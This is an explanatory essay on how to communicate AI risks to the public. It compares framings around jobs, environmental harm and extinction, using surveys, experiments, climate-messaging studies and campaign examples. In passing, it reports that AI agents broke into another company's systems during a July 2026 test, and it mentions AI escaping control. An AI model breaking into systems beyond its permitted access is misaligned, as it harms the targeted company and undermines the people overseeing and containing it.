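A more serious problem for personal framing is that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This fits the earlier research on voting, in which people found it hard to link their own lives to public policy. If a campaigner convinces a bookkeeper that AI threatens her job, she may sign up for a course instead of writing to her representative. She might be more likely to write if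 she heard that AI threatened a million bookkeepers' jobs.

A British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, describes the trial. The research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act.

| Harm from AI | Score for willingness to act |
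|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scale presumably gives the most mobilising harm a score of 100, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the trial more informative than a test of preferences alone.

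Messages about extinction mobilised people least in both tests. Messages about jobs came first in the American test, which had no messages about the environment, but well behind the environment in the other. The tests were also run in different countries with different methods. According to the LessWrong post, people were more likely to act if they were angry, if the harm was happening now and if they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, so fear for oneself doesn't seem to have moved them.

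### What happens when people read about the dangers?

Giving people more detail about dangers doesn't seem to make them much more worried. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an experiment within the Clearer Thinking survey. All 403 participants read one-sentence definitions of 16 dangers, and about half also read longer descriptions with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice and call the parents to ask for money. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be due to chance.

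Travis M. suggests that people may have already had stable views, been too worried for the descriptions to add much, or based their concern on values as much as on facts. But the study was too small to show that descriptions make no difference. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points. The descriptions were also mostly about what AI might do to people in general, so the study didn't test what happens when someone learns about a danger to herself.

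*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found an effect near the top of that range, with far more people. Its three experiments in 2024 divided 10,800 Americans and Britons into groups that read news headlines about AI as an existential threat, about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group that read nothing. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

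| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Final experiment, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

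Only one result, the −0.42, supports critics who say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. That result didn't recur in the larger experiment. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. In the Clearer Thinking survey, those who were more concerned about one danger tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the same argument, citing the headline experiments.

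Governments, however, have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. A minister's office that spends a year on a superintelligence treaty may have no staff left to work on a law about biased hiring software.

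Hoes and Gilardi also analyzed only whether talk of extinction distracts people from more immediate harms. Many campaigners on extinction worry about the reverse, that talk of jobs and chatbots will make people forget the larger danger. And the experiments can't show what years of campaigning would do, because participants answered right after reading a few headlines.

### Climate campaigners tried this first

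Climate campaigners have long hoped that showing people local damage would make them care more. Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, gave 161 people in Britain the same information about climate change, with maps and pictures of flooding either in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. People who saw the distant version thought the effects were more severe. Participants were also more positive about cutting emissions when they considered the social aspects of climate change than when they considered the personal ones.

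This makes sense if the personal effects really are smaller. Asking a dentist what AI will do to her draws her attention to the part of the problem she has the least reason to fear, so she may come away less worried than if the conversation had been about the country.

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, reviewed the four trials of local framing that they knew of, including Spence and Pidgeon's. Three found no effect on people's support for action. In the fourth, posters about local damage made people more engaged than no poster did, while a poster about distant damage had no such effect. But the local posters also covered different kinds of damage, such as forest fires, so distance may not explain the result.

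Brügger and colleagues then ran two experiments, expecting a nearby danger to change what people base their decisions on without making them more willing to act overall. People who read about local effects of climate change relied more on how afraid they felt, while those who read about distant effects relied more on how sceptical they were about climate change. But when the researchers tried to raise or lower people's fear, the expected pattern appeared only for the fear people reported.

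Their first experiment used a very mild form of local framing. The 80 students read nearly identical texts, one of which mentioned the UK in three places where the other mentioned the whole world. A separate task gave no sign that the change had made anyone think more concretely. A letter telling a family that its own street will flood might have a much larger effect.

Some evidence favours making the danger feel closer. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action in a trial of 59,440 people in 63 countries. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* reports that, in this trial, an exercise that made climate change feel closer did most to strengthen people's belief that it threatens society. Support for climate policies rose most after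 a different exercise, which drew attention to other people by linking participants with future generations.

Surveys are more encouraging than experiments. *Climate change from a distance* reports that in two representative surveys of just over 200 Australians each, people who felt closer to climate change did more about it. But when the same researchers tried to make 319 people feel closer to it, those people did no more than before. This is probably because people who already care about the environment both take action and see climate change as close. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports a German experiment that did find an effect, but it also describes the earlier experiments as inconsistent.

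### The gap can close while people feel safer

Another approach is to try to reduce unrealistic optimism directly. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* (Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments that tried this for COVID-19 with 1,831 Poles. One of the researchers, Paweł Muniak, later wrote the SWPS University report on AI. Participants rated, from 1 to 11, how likely they were to catch the virus and how likely a friend of the same age and gender was to catch it.

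| What participants saw first | Own risk | Friend's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing | 5.65 | 6.22 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 1: an article about people following the health rules | 5.99 | 6.08 | 0.09 |
| Experiment 2: nothing | 6.43 | 7.14 | 0.71 |
| Experiment 2: a video of people ignoring the rules | 6.09 | 6.16 | 0.07 |

Both the article and the video almost eliminated the gap, but in different ways. Compared with the control group, people who read the article rated their own risk slightly higher and their friend's slightly lower. People who watched the video rated both risks lower, their friend's by almost a full point, so they felt safer than the control group did.

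The third experiment also found no gap after articles about people following the rules or videos of people ignoring them. *Exposing People to Others Not Following Recommendations Reduces Unrealistic Optimism* (Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues, 2023) again found that seeing others ignore medical advice reduced optimism. Dolinski and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone became more careful. Their participants, mostly women, subscribed to a university newsletter, so other people might respond differently.

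A campaign that aims only to close the self-other gap could therefore count greater complacency as a success. But the article does suggest an approach that educators could try with AI. If a bookkeeper feels safe because she is learning to use new software, they could tell her that most other bookkeepers are doing the same. That would remove a bad reason for thinking she is at less risk than they are. It wouldn't change her mind if she felt safe because her employer was short of staff.

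### What campaigners do, and why

Some groups warn about extinction directly, including PauseAI, which organises protests, and ControlAI, which lobbies politicians. Supporters of this approach can argue that people deserve to hear the main reason for a policy, and that nobody will accept strict limits on superintelligence without knowing what the limits are meant to prevent. A voter who has only heard about lost jobs might reasonably prefer better unemployment benefits to such limits.

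According to the LessWrong post, a three-person team at ControlAI used the direct approach to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Unlike an advertisement, a lobbyist can answer a politician's questions for half an hour, which may help with the problems of unfamiliarity and exponential growth.

Extinction warnings can also win broad public agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But agreeing with a poll statement takes little effort, and PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people.

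The LessWrong post contrasts that protest with a petition that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center project in a small Pennsylvania town. This isn't a fair comparison, because signing a petition takes a minute and going to a protest can take a day. The petitioners also had a much easier goal, since they wanted to stop one building and the protesters wanted to change what some of the world's richest companies do.

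Even so, opposition to data centers is far larger than any movement about extinction. In the March 2026 poll that Birnbaum covered, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. According to the LessWrong post, there are over 800 local opposition groups in 49 states, and opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025.

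These groups have a harm they can see and a project they can block, but most aren't campaigning against AI. A developer who paid residents' electricity bills and used less water might satisfy them without making AI any safer. Companies can also try to change people's minds. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation.

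The same problem arises with jobs and children. Campaigners who win support by talking about present harms may get policies that deal only with those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this could happen and give age limits on chatbots as an example. They think other measures would help with both present and future dangers. The table gives a rough estimate of how much some possible policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

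| Policy | Present harm that could prompt it | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Harm to children | Almost none |
| Grants for retraining | Job losses | None |
| Refusing permission for a data center | Power bills, water use and noise | Little, if the company builds elsewhere |
| Safety tests before release | Suicides linked to chatbots | Some, if the tests look for dangerous abilities |
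| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Distrust of AI companies | More, if auditors can inspect unreleased systems |

The details of a law matter more than the harm that prompted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. A law that only required companies to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm would not have prevented this, but it might have been prevented by a law that let independent inspectors examine how companies contain their most capable systems.

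The LessWrong post gives a British example of a narrow case leading to broad rules. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death, and her father campaigned for change. The Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than the material she had seen, and ministers can extend it. But most of what they have added concerns harmful content and conduct online. Going from a law on chatbots and teenagers to controls on superintelligence would be a much bigger step.

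Campaigners can talk about both present and future harms. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to rate messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that worked with all four groups. The story starts with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moves on to the July break-in, and ends with possible catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and the results for the whole story don't show which part persuaded people.

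### Did autumn 2026 prove the extinction campaigners right?

In a November 2025 paper, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that public concern about extinction was growing. That has changed, at least on the left, where concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply in YouGov's surveys between 2023 and September 2026. In the Politico poll The Blaze reported that month, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue.

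This weakens the claim that people can't engage with extinction. If reminders of death always made people dismiss the message, liberals would have dismissed it too. But warnings alone probably didn't cause the rise, since people had been hearing them for three years. The July break-in happened in between, followed by warnings from people inside the AI companies.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own theory can explain this. They point out that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Until July 2026, most people's examples of AI escaping control came from films. The break-in gave campaigners a real example, although it didn't threaten most people personally.

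Their main claim was about getting people to act, so a rise in concern doesn't refute it. In early summer, voters who thought extinction was likely were hardly more inclined than others to rank AI as a top issue, and the most visible political action in November was against data centers. A surge in petitions, donations or votes over extinction would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

The new concern may also be politically divisive. In October 2025, Travis M. found that neither conservatism nor progressivism predicted people's overall concern about AI, and warned that progress would become harder if the issue turned partisan. Eleven months later, liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart on extinction. But CBS News reported the same month that views on AI didn't closely follow party lines, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other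 ways.

### Correcting mistakes without spreading fear

A campaigner may want as many people as possible to worry, but an educator should want people's beliefs to be accurate. In the earlier example of 100 workers who might lose their jobs to AI, the 80 less exposed workers judge their risk correctly, while the 20 exposed workers estimate theirs at half its true level. The table compares a campaign that frightens everyone into raising their estimate by ten percentage points with one that informs only the exposed workers.

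| | True risk | Estimate before | After frightening everyone | After informing the exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 less exposed workers | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 20 exposed workers | 30% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Average of all 100 | 10% | 7% | 17% | 10% |

Frightening everyone makes the exposed workers' expectations more accurate, but it makes the other 80 workers' expectations wrong. The average error rises from 3 points to 9. Some of the 80 might then pay for training they don't need or turn down a good job because they expect it to disappear.

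Nobody knows each worker's true risk, so an educator can't tell a bookkeeper that she has a 30% chance of losing her job. But the educator can tell her which of her tasks AI already does well, whether firms like hers are still hiring, and which skills employers want. She can then revise her estimate in either direction, and learning that her job is safer than she thought is as useful as learning that it's less safe.

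Personal information is most useful when people can act on it. Spence and Pidgeon cite research suggesting that frightening messages work best when people feel vulnerable, think they can protect themselves and don't have to give up much to do so. The retired nurse probably underestimates her risk from scams, so she would benefit from hearing that criminals can copy her son's voice, and that if a caller who sounds like him asks for money, she should hang up and call his usual number. Telling her that AI threatens her livelihood would mislead her.

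Extinction is harder to teach about because experts disagree so much about how likely it is. But an educator can help people understand what their own views imply without settling that question. A 40-year-old who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next 30 years, may never have worked out that this implies about a 9% chance that she will die from it. If that seems far too high to her, she may decide that 10% was too high as well.
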